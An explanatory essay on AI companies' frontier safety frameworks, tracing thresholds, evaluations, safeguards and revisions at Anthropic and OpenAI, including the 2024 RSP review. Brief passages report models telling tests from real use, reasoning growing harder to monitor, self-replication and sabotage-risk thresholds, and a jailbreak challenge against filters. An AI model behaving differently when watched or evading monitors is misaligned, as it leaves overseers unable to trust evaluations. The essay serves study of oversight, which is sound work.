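# AI Companies' Safety Frameworks: Fixed Public Commitments or Continuing Learning Processes

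## What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The framework states which dangerous abilities the company will test for, how strong an ability must be to require action, and what the company will then do. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. They also reported that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have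 begun to write some practices into law.

Most frameworks cover only a small part of what can go wrong with AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies mostly handle lesser harms through other policies, though Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks also cover matters such as unlawful discrimination.

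### From threat model to decision

A framework starts from a threat model, which describes how someone, or the AI model itself, could use a particular ability to cause a particular disaster. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two ways to build a threat model. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crisis, and ask how a model might help cause it, or they can start with something a model does well and ask how it might lead to harm. OpenAI gives its closest attention only to abilities that pass five tests. The path to harm must be plausible, the ability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The outcome must also have been impossible with the tools available in about 2021, and the damage must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

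The next element is the capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places one at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats is a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, meaning help beyond what the tools of 2021 could have given them. Both definitions require a judgment about what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help, and companies disagree about whether that is a weakness. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities,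 quotes Microsoft defending qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. xAI and Magic, a coding company, rely more on scores in standard tests. Outsiders can check scores more easily, but scores may be a poor measure of the danger.

The company runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Some are question sets or simulated hacking tasks, and others are trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. Testers have to draw out the most the model can do, a process called elicitation, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. This has become harder because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

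If the model has reached the threshold, the company applies safeguards. Some limit what users can get from the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers or rules that reserve certain abilities for vetted customers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters.

The last part of a framework covers how the company decides what to do with a model. The company can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold if safeguards reduce the risk to a level it accepts. Otherwise, it holds the model back or stops developing it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer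 normally make the final decision.

Only some of the frameworks have every part. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine contain capability thresholds, seven cover elicitation, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. All twelve provide for updates to the framework.

### One rule, from test result to release

For example, suppose a company has adopted this rule: *if* the share of novices who can write a workable plan for producing a known biological agent is more than twice as high with a model as with only a search engine, *then* the company will not release the model until expert testers fail to get such help past its filters and the weights are under stricter security.

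The company recruits 100 volunteers who have taken one introductory biology course. Fifty get a search engine. The other fifty also get a version of the new model that the company has trained not to refuse. Specialists mark the plans without knowing who had which tools. Six people in the search-only group succeed (12%), compared with fourteen in the model group (28%), or 2.3 times as many.

The model appears to have crossed the threshold. But with groups this small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1, meaning the model made no difference, to about 5.6. "More than doubles" in the rule could refer to either the measured ratio or the true one. The staff decide they cannot rule out a real doubling, so they treat the threshold as met.

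The "then" half of the rule now applies. Engineers switch on a filter that screens both questions and answers, and twenty hired experts spend two weeks trying to get around it. Three of them succeed with the same trick, so the company postpones the release and engineers retrain the filter. In a second round, nobody extracts a full plan, though one tester obtains a fragment. Meanwhile, the security team moves the weights to a more isolated system.

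The advisory group must then decide whether the fragment counts as "such help". It concludes that the fragment adds nothing to what a textbook already provides and recommends release. The chief executive agrees, and a board committee receives the papers. The public gets the model with its filter on, while a few vetted laboratories get a less restricted version. Twice in this story, the outcome depended on how someone inside the company interpreted the rule.

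OpenAI went through a similar sequence in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI tightened its security and paused activities with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. After further evaluations, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it judged the strengthened safeguards sufficient.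 It released Astra on September 3, initially limiting the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is also ambiguous about when a halt must begin. For a model at the Critical level, it calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards of a Critical standard. In August OpenAI stopped some work on Astra and let other work continue. That fits the rule if the duty to halt begins only when the company concludes that a model has reached the threshold, but a stricter reader could say that strong suspicion should have been enough.

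### The framework and the system card

Companies usually publish a system card with a major release, and readers easily confuse it with the framework. A system card reports what the developer tested on one model, what it found and which safeguards it applied. The framework is the developer's general policy for judging its models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the system card for Astra, reports that the model reached the Critical threshold defined in OpenAI's framework. It also reports that the model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards better than its predecessor did, and that its written reasoning has become harder to monitor.

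Anthropic's documents divide in the same way. Under the version of the RSP in force in early February 2026, the company had to make a written case about the risk of a model pursuing its own goals once the model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. In that model's system card, however, the company warned that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold. A system card can show that a threshold has become difficult to apply, but the company has to revise the framework to change the threshold. Since 2026 Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, which assess its models together every few months.

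### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first RSP on September 19 of that year. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes that version as pairing capability levels with required sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates the company's first FSF to May 17, 2024. All three companies have revised their frameworks since, Anthropic and Google DeepMind several times.

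Governments then spread the practice. On May 21, 2024, at a summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which called for each to publish its own framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists some of the signatories, including Amazon and IBM in the United States, Mistral AI in Europe, G42 in the Middle East and Zhipu in China. Four more companies joined later.

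By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from March 2025, lists the same twelve, along with companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but fallen short. Six of these had published nothing by then: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

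### Who uses a framework, and for what

The staff who run the evaluations need to know what to test, how often, and who judges the result. They also need room to fix a poor test. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Staff also need firm wording. Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches of the RSP anonymously, but this is little help if a rule is too vague for anyone to tell when the company has broken it.

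Directors need to know which decisions are theirs and to get the evidence in time to act on it. Anthropic's board approves every change to the RSP, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Regulators want a text they can check a company's conduct against, especially now that California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Outside evaluators want access, a standard that stays fixed long enough to apply, and freedom to publish their findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) sets out protocols for the four research groups the company had begun to host as assessors. The protocols cover a secure place to work on site, a way of settling disputes, and publication.

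Rival companies read each other's frameworks partly to borrow from them. OpenAI acknowledges that its capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta informed its five tests for threat models. Companies also look for signs that they can be cautious without losing their place in the market. The Frontier Model Forum says that a company that measures risk against a fixed historical baseline may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. But if the company counts only the risk that its model adds to what is already available, each release can look acceptable while the total risk rises, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

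These needs conflict when a company wants to change something. Suppose that, halfway through the invented biology trial, the staff realise that the specialists have been rewarding fluent prose, and they want to switch at once to a supervised laboratory exercise that would measure the danger better. A director would ask whether the new test happens to let this model through. An evaluator who had checked the company's previous model could no longer compare the two results, a regulator would have to work out which version of the rule applied on the day of release, and a competitor might suspect that the company had found the old rule too expensive. OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026. While it was still assessing Astra under its Preparedness Framework, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework itself would have to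 evolve. The staff in the example are right about the test, but the others have good reason to distrust a rule that its author can rewrite during the trial. So it is an open question whether a framework works better as a fixed public promise or as an internal routine that the company revises as it learns.

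## Fixed commitment, living document and learning routine: what the terms mean

A fixed public commitment is a company's published promise to act in a specific way, which others expect it to keep even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. A living document is a published policy that the company says it will revise as it gains experience. A learning routine is an internal practice, published or not, of regularly testing, reviewing and correcting how the company manages risk.

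One policy can be a fixed commitment, a living document and a learning routine at the same time. Anthropic introduced the RSP in 2023 as "a public commitment to a concrete framework" and said the framework would evolve. In the 2024 version, it also called the RSP an "internal operating procedure". This mixture has misled people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky (2026) admitted that readers could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not change course later. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

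### Four questions inside one contrast

The contrast between a promise and a routine combines several separate questions, including whether outsiders can read the rule and how hard it is to change. The difficulty of changing it depends on who has to agree and how much notice they must give. Anthropic's board has to approve any change to the RSP, and the company has promised to publish the new text before it takes effect. This makes the RSP harder to change than a rule that needs only a manager's approval, but no outsider can veto a change. Other public documents are easier to change. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments", according to GovAI.

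Rules also differ in whether they cover outcomes or procedure. An outcome rule sets what must be true of a model or its protection, for instance that expert testers cannot get seriously dangerous help from it. A procedural rule sets the steps staff must take, such as testing every three months. Staff can follow every procedural rule and still release a dangerous model if their tests are poor, so an outside review that checks only procedure may miss the danger. In 2024 Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

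| | Rule about an outcome | Rule about a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Public, harder to revise** | Anthropic's 2023 rule that expert testers must fail to get catastrophic help from an ASL-3 model before release | Anthropic's 2023 rule to test its models every three months |
| **Public, easier to revise** | A published target for the share of attacks that filters stop, which the company may drop at will (invented) | Anthropic's 2026 Roadmap goal of launching ambitious security research projects |
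| **Private, harder to revise** | A contract term that holds a distributor of Anthropic's models to a similar standard of security | A contract term that gives a customer the right to a yearly audit (invented) |
| **Private, easier to revise** | Anthropic's unpublished list of weapons-related abilities that would call for stronger safeguards | A testing team's own checklist of prompting techniques (invented) |

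The contract terms are private but more binding than the Roadmap, because neither party can change them alone. Whether a rule is public therefore does not determine how fixed it is.

In any cell of the table, what people do may differ from what they have written. Chris Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, called the account people give of their conduct their "espoused theory" and the rules that govern it their "theory-in-use". A safety framework is a company's espoused theory, and its theory-in-use is what staff do when a model gets an awkward result.

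### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Argyris, who taught at Harvard, defined learning in an organisation as finding and correcting errors. His example of single-loop learning was a thermostat that turns the heat on or off to keep a room at 68 degrees. In double-loop learning, the thermostat would ask whether 68 degrees was the right setting. Argyris and his colleague Donald Schön defined the two terms more formally in 1978, in a passage that the education site infed reprints in its article *Chris Argyris*. Learning is single-loop when correcting the error lets the organisation "carry on its present policies", and double-loop when the correction changes the underlying norms, policies or objectives.

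In the first RSP, one capability threshold concerned a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic set it at a 50% success rate on simpler tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. Switching on ASL-3 safeguards because a model scores 50% is single-loop learning, and so is hiring more testers after a late round of tests. In October 2024 Anthropic reconsidered the threshold itself. It concluded that the ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation.

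A promise can require double-loop learning. Under the first RSP, if a model triggered a test without sufficient safeguards in place, Anthropic had to pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company had to write new tests and revise the RSP before resuming training.

Argyris thought that most organisations suppress double-loop learning without realising it, because questioning a policy often means questioning somebody's competence or loyalty. He described the top managers of a large newspaper who competed with one another and believed that a clearer structure and a better financial information system would solve the problem. A year after they installed both, some errors had gone, but the harder ones were now hidden inside the new system. According to infed's article, Argyris and his associates did most of the research on these ideas, so his claims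 about how rarely organisations manage double-loop learning need some caution, though the distinction is still useful.

Double-loop learning does not always improve a policy, however. A company that drops a threshold because its next model would cross it has engaged in double-loop learning, since it has questioned its policy and changed it. Its managers may sincerely believe they have corrected an error, because people often think a rule is mistaken when it holds them back.

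### How to tell learning from weakening

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group SaferAI, reports that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places when it revised its framework. The study says that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening without a list of changes and the reasons for them.

A company that changes a safety rule because it has learned something should be able to say what it learned. Because reasons are easy to invent afterwards, the evidence should predate the decision, and ideally someone outside the company saw it at the time. If the company drops a test because it was misleading, it should also find another way to catch the danger the test was meant to detect, or explain why that danger no longer matters.

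The remaining test can only be applied to a series of changes. A company that is correcting honest mistakes should find that some of its rules were too lax, and tightening them will take time or money. If tightening and loosening were equally likely, the chance of six loosenings in a row would be 1 in 64. But loosening may be more likely, because Anthropic designed its first tests to give warning early, and such tests are more likely to prove too strict than too lax. A run of convenient changes is a reason to ask for a better explanation, but it does not prove bad faith.

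### Anthropic's October 2024 review

Anthropic published its first review of its own compliance in October 2024, along with version 2.0 of the RSP. It reported four shortfalls and judged that each posed minimal risk. In the best known, a round of tests finished three days late, and the company later doubled the interval between tests from three months to six.

Some of the tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester tells the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, in which the tester takes several attempts and keeps the best. Anthropic responded by tracking such gaps systematically, which was a single-loop correction. Staff had also replaced the tasks in the test of autonomous abilities without revising the RSP, although its wording could be read as requiring a revision.

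The fourth shortfall concerned a safety margin. The first RSP required tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed to reach its ability without better training methods. Anthropic aimed to set the tests so that they gave warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. A model that just avoided the warning in one round could then grow fourfold before the next and still be short of the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5. But in one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish this margin. Anthropic said its current techniques could not predict the margin with confidence, and it removed the sixfold figure from the new RSP.

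There is a good case that Anthropic lengthened the interval because of what it had learned. In its list of changes, the company explained that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. The missing elicitation techniques fit that explanation, and a poor test that wrongly clears a model may do more harm than a good test a few months later. The three extra days had also improved the tests, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). The company kept the trigger at a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a much more capable model would still need a full assessment before six months had passed. Even the relaxed rule was unusually specific for the industry. Stelling and colleagues later gave Anthropic full marks for it because no other company set both a time interval and an increase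 in compute, while seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

The first argument that the change was a loosening is that it was out of proportion to the delay. The tests were late by about 3% of the interval, and Anthropic doubled the interval when it could have hired more testers or allowed a short grace period. Lack of time also doesn't obviously explain the missing techniques, since chain-of-thought prompting can be as simple as an extra line of instructions.

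The new wording also left gaps. Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, noted that staff would "routinely" check whether six months had passed since the last full assessment, but that the policy did not define "routinely". If they checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, the full assessment would not begin until the second check. A commenter on the post pointed out that the old deadline had applied to finishing the tests, while the new interval seemed to apply to starting them. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that the rule already meant at least every six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was the intention, but he wanted a commitment that outsiders could cite. He thought six months was fine for the time being, but not once models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up.

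They also disagreed about elicitation. Anthropic had said the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but Stein-Perlman did not believe it. The Anthropic employee then conceded that there had been significant under-elicitation, but said the model was too far from the thresholds for better techniques to be likely to push it past them. Stein-Perlman agreed on that last point. The model was therefore probably safe because it was weak, and the tests provided less evidence of its safety than Anthropic's review suggested.

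Anthropic clearly gave a reason for the longer interval, but the evidence for it is limited. Although the shortfalls came before the new rule, Anthropic published no comparison of results with and without the extra days. The benefit of three more days is also little help in deciding whether the interval should be four months or six. The company had been planning a rewrite for some time, and its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published that May, said an update was already under way.

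The old interval was meant to catch improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and fine-tuning. A more thorough test every six months finds more of what a model can do at the time of testing, but it may pick up a new technique three months later than before. Anthropic partly made up for this delay by requiring staff to forecast how far results might improve before the next round. The longer interval saved work, but other parts of the same rewrite added some. The company now had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless staff could show that it was well short of it.

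On balance, the longer interval looks more like learning than evasion, although the evidence supported a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. Dropping the sixfold margin is harder to defend. Anthropic may have been right that nobody could measure it, but the margin made it reasonable to keep training a model during the tests. Anthropic replaced it with a general duty to provide "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. A SaferAI researcher, whom a reader quoted in the same comments, had expected the RSP to become more specific as the company gained experience, but on this point it became less specific.

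### When text and practice change separately

The October 2024 review came with both a new text and new practices. In April 2026, by its own account, Anthropic changed only the text. One of the policy's thresholds concerned AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers had noticed that this could mean either doubling the overall pace at which AI abilities improve or merely doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall pace and said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance.

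If the staff had always understood the threshold that way, they had learned about their wording but not about the risk. The edit does well on the first three tests because Anthropic gave a reason, readers had commented beforehand, and the threshold still serves the same purpose. But anyone who had relied on the other meaning would have expected the company to act sooner, because researchers' productivity would probably double before progress, which also depends on computing power. A clarification can therefore reduce what outsiders can hold a company to even when its staff behave no differently. Internal records from before April, showing how the staff had applied the threshold, would settle whether that happened here.

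A few months earlier, practice had changed while the text stayed the same. Anthropic was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and the judgments were more subjective than it liked. Some of the evidence came from its own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) discusses an internal survey about Claude Opus 4.6. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had never directly given a probability below 50% that the model could soon stand in for a junior researcher.

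Anthropic promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write a report on the risk of sabotage by every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, without waiting for certainty or for a new RSP. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026. This change passes all the tests, including the one on burden, because the company took on work that its framework did not yet require. Anyone who judged the company's learning by comparing versions of the RSP would have missed it. But only changes to the RSP needed the board's approval, so Anthropic could presumably have dropped the new reports without it. Two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report, the company rewrote the RSP and made regular Risk Reports part of it.

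Practice can also change before the text does, in ways that are harder to judge. When Anthropic's staff replaced the autonomy tasks before the 2024 review, the company said the new tasks measured the intended ability better. Stein-Perlman at first accused it of passing off a threshold as only a warning line. Because Anthropic had published both the RSP's appendix and a later test report, other readers could compare their wording, and they found that the appendix had called the original five tasks placeholders. Stein-Perlman then withdrew the accusation.

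## How a public commitment can make a company act

The people who first proposed these frameworks expected a published text to change what a company did. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared a week after Anthropic's first RSP. It describes a policy with the elements that many later frameworks share, from capability thresholds to a readiness to pause. METR also asked for accountability, meaning that outsiders could check and criticise the company's actions and that policy changes would not be "rushed or opaque".

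METR gave the example of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer would have to keep the model from all users, including its own staff, unless it could reliably stop them from getting that help. If the developer could not protect the model's weights from theft, it would have to secure them as well as it could and avoid building more such models in the meantime. For a model that could cause human extinction, METR suggested that a company might commit to an indefinite pause.

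The conditional form helped win support for the idea. People who want to halt AI development and people who think it is too early to worry can accept the same rule, because it restricts a company only if tests find something dangerous. Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) defended such policies as a concrete alternative to calls for a general pause, which he found vague.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs to replace regulation. Because a cautious company might slow down while reckless ones went ahead, METR also suggested an escape clause. A company could continue development if it believed that other developers' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was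 using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first RSP had a clause for an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the 2024 version broadened this clause so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

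### The three goals

Karnofsky helped METR develop and promote the idea, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the original proposal had three goals. The first was to create a forcing function, a rule that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. If a company has said that a certain kind of model isn't safe to train without certain safeguards, it should try hard to have them ready. The second was to provide a testbed for regulation, since governments can more easily require a practice that companies have already tried. The third was for companies, governments and researchers to reach a shared understanding of the risks and of what would reduce them.

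Karnofsky argues that these goals never depended on an unbreakable promise. The forcing function, for instance, could work as long as a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly linked to safety. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. But in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called its commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post recalled that almost every Anthropic employee he had asked told him to hold the company to the RSP as an explicit commitment.

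By early 2026 the hopes for regulation and shared understanding had only partly come true. Karnofsky wrote that much of what the most promising laws required was simply having a policy of this kind, and that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. Anthropic reported that its tests could not settle how dangerous its models were. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high. Such uncertain results gave other companies and governments little reason to act. Karnofsky now thinks METR's escape clause relied on too strong an assumption, that there would be a recognisable point at which a company could announce that AI had become unsafe and expect others to listen.

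### Why promise early and in public

The argument for a fixed commitment is that a company expecting its judgment to get worse under pressure should decide in advance what it will do. Its reasons to relax safeguards are strongest when a model reaches a threshold. By then it has paid for the training, its rivals may be close behind, and every week of extra work on safeguards delays a product that is otherwise ready. Two years earlier, it could have promised the same safeguards without giving anything up.

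But the company also knows most about the model at that moment. Staff who have spent weeks testing it may understand the danger far better than whoever wrote the policy. A company can use their knowledge without leaving everything to the last minute by deciding in advance who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) keeps the company's 2024 rule, which puts that burden on staff who want to clear a model. The company must apply the stronger safeguards unless staff have good evidence that the model doesn't need them. Staff still have to judge that evidence, so the pressure remains, and Karnofsky says he felt pushed towards reassuring conclusions.

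An early promise also has to increase what a company loses by giving way. Suppose that keeping a safeguard would cost a company C, and that dropping it would expose the company to expected losses of H, for example from lawsuits after an accident. A company that considers only its own interests keeps the safeguard when C is less than H. A public promise adds a reputational loss, R, to dropping it, so the promise changes the decision only if C is between H and H + R. If C is lower, the company would have kept the safeguard anyway, and if C is higher, it will drop the safeguard despite the damage to its reputation.

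GovAI thinks Anthropic would have damaged its reputation by releasing a model without adequate safeguards under its old pause commitment. The release would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly intervention by regulators. Even so, GovAI had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and in February 2026 the company dropped the commitment. This did hurt its reputation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, devoted an essay to Anthropic's retreat from its earlier commitments and asked how far it had broken promises. GovAI also reports that some people lost trust in the company's commitments.

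The objection is still serious for the most expensive safeguards. Karnofsky believed protecting the weights from state-backed attackers within about two years would require Anthropic to pause, potentially for years, or to restrict its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He does not think any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, R is large enough to make a company build a difficult filter or delay a launch by a few weeks, but not to make it stop competing at the frontier.

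Making a promise hard to break doesn't help if it names the wrong measures. Karnofsky calls rigid commitments a "double-edged sword". A commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote it foresaw the situation well, but harder to do the right thing if they didn't. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording and ignore its purpose, and the people who have to carry it out are often those who would otherwise be doing more useful safety work.

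A company can avoid some of this by committing to an outcome and leaving the method open. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for released models required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" their dangerous abilities. Engineers could choose how to achieve that and replace a technique that stopped working. The drawback is that somebody has to decide how robust is enough, usually when the model is nearly ready.

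Finally, the argument assumes that the company cannot easily rewrite its promise, but sometimes it can. Version 2.2 of the RSP took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The new version changed a footnote so that the security standard covered fewer kinds of attacker. Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had also changed an earlier commitment about ASL-4 before that release. Version 2.2 left the content of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update".

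Larger changes were harder, probably because more people would notice them. Karnofsky began to push for the 2026 redesign in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. He says the idea that Anthropic can revise the RSP at any time does not "seem remotely accurate", though he would have liked somewhat less friction. To drop a pause commitment it had advertised for two years, Anthropic needed a long internal debate and a public explanation. Changing a footnote about insiders was much easier, even though it altered which thieves the company had to guard against. A company can therefore keep its best-known promise while narrowing the terms that determine what it requires.

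### Anthropic's work towards ASL-3

The best evidence that a framework can make a company act is Anthropic's preparation for ASL-3, which covers both misuse of its models and theft of their weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to put stronger protections in place for its next most advanced model, whether or not that model turned out to need them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still well below the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it had improved on related tasks. Anthropic wanted the protections ready in time and expected to have to correct mistakes in the first version.

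Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It said it might return to the weaker protections if further tests showed they were enough. Because the company had started work on the safeguards early, it did not have to choose between delaying a finished model and releasing it without them.

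Karnofsky gives the RSP most credit for the models' resistance to jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to produce answers its developer has tried to block. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of resistance without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized new filters largely because the policy created pressure for them. Engineers also had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them fast and inexpensive to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate questions were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same protections.

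The people responsible for these tasks worked in different departments under different managers, and not all of them agreed about the danger. Anyone with a more urgent deadline could have put the work off. Because of the RSP, they all knew that the company had publicly committed to this goal and that its leaders supported it. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many of the departments and had a say in decisions that might weaken the protections. Anthropic had already reported in May 2024 that a clearly stated policy gave it a structured framework.

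The filters seem to have made misuse much harder, at least in tests. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get a protected model to answer eight dangerous questions. Of the 339 who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight. The filters Anthropic later put into service were smaller than the ones tested and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so the result may overstate how well the final system works. Karnofsky is not sure the work deserved all the energy it received, because it addressed such a narrow range of misuse.

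The effect on security was mixed. The RSP led Anthropic to expand its security staff faster and to concentrate on protecting model weights. The company counted more than 100 new controls, including a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. It worked especially hard to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable but debatable bet. He worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from dull improvements that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack.

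Staff also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. Some believed that ASL-3 required protection even against technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees. He believes Anthropic would probably have met this easier standard without the new limits on data flow.

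The May 2025 footnote settled the dispute in favour of the easier reading. According to Anthropic's policy page, the RSP had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as those who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Critics and Anthropic employees still disagreed about whether "insiders" included employees of the cloud companies that host the models. The change may have been a sensible correction of an impossible demand, but it came days before the standard first applied to a released model, when outsiders had most reason to suspect that the company was adjusting the rule to fit what it had built.

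### Writing the safeguards down

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wanted a document explaining to its board and the public why it believed the safeguards against misuse met the standard. Karnofsky worked on it and found the exercise useful in itself. The writers had to bring together information from many parts of the company, which showed them where the protections were weakest and which points the argument depended on most.

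Anthropic admits some of this in the published version. It says that people could reasonably read the RSP's standard in several ways, including stricter ones, but it took the standard to require "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to catastrophic misuse. It did not claim to have blocked every path or made any single protection perfect. It says it has less protection against people who need only a little help from a model, or who try approaches it did not focus on. It considers these cases less likely but acknowledges that it may be wrong.

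Anthropic defended the more lenient reading partly by pointing out that the RSP called for "proportional" and "iterative" risk management. It was using language that marked the policy as open to revision to help decide how much the commitment required. A sceptic could fairly complain that the company interpreted its own promise when a strict interpretation would have been most burdensome, though the report did disclose which interpretation it had chosen.

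Once the report existed, it affected later decisions. If anyone learned of a change that could seriously weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The company would also reassess the whole argument at least once a year. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues wanted to change how the filters worked or to exempt a customer, somebody often said they would have to explain it in the next update. He liked this because it discouraged changes that increased risk but still allowed them when the company had a good reason.

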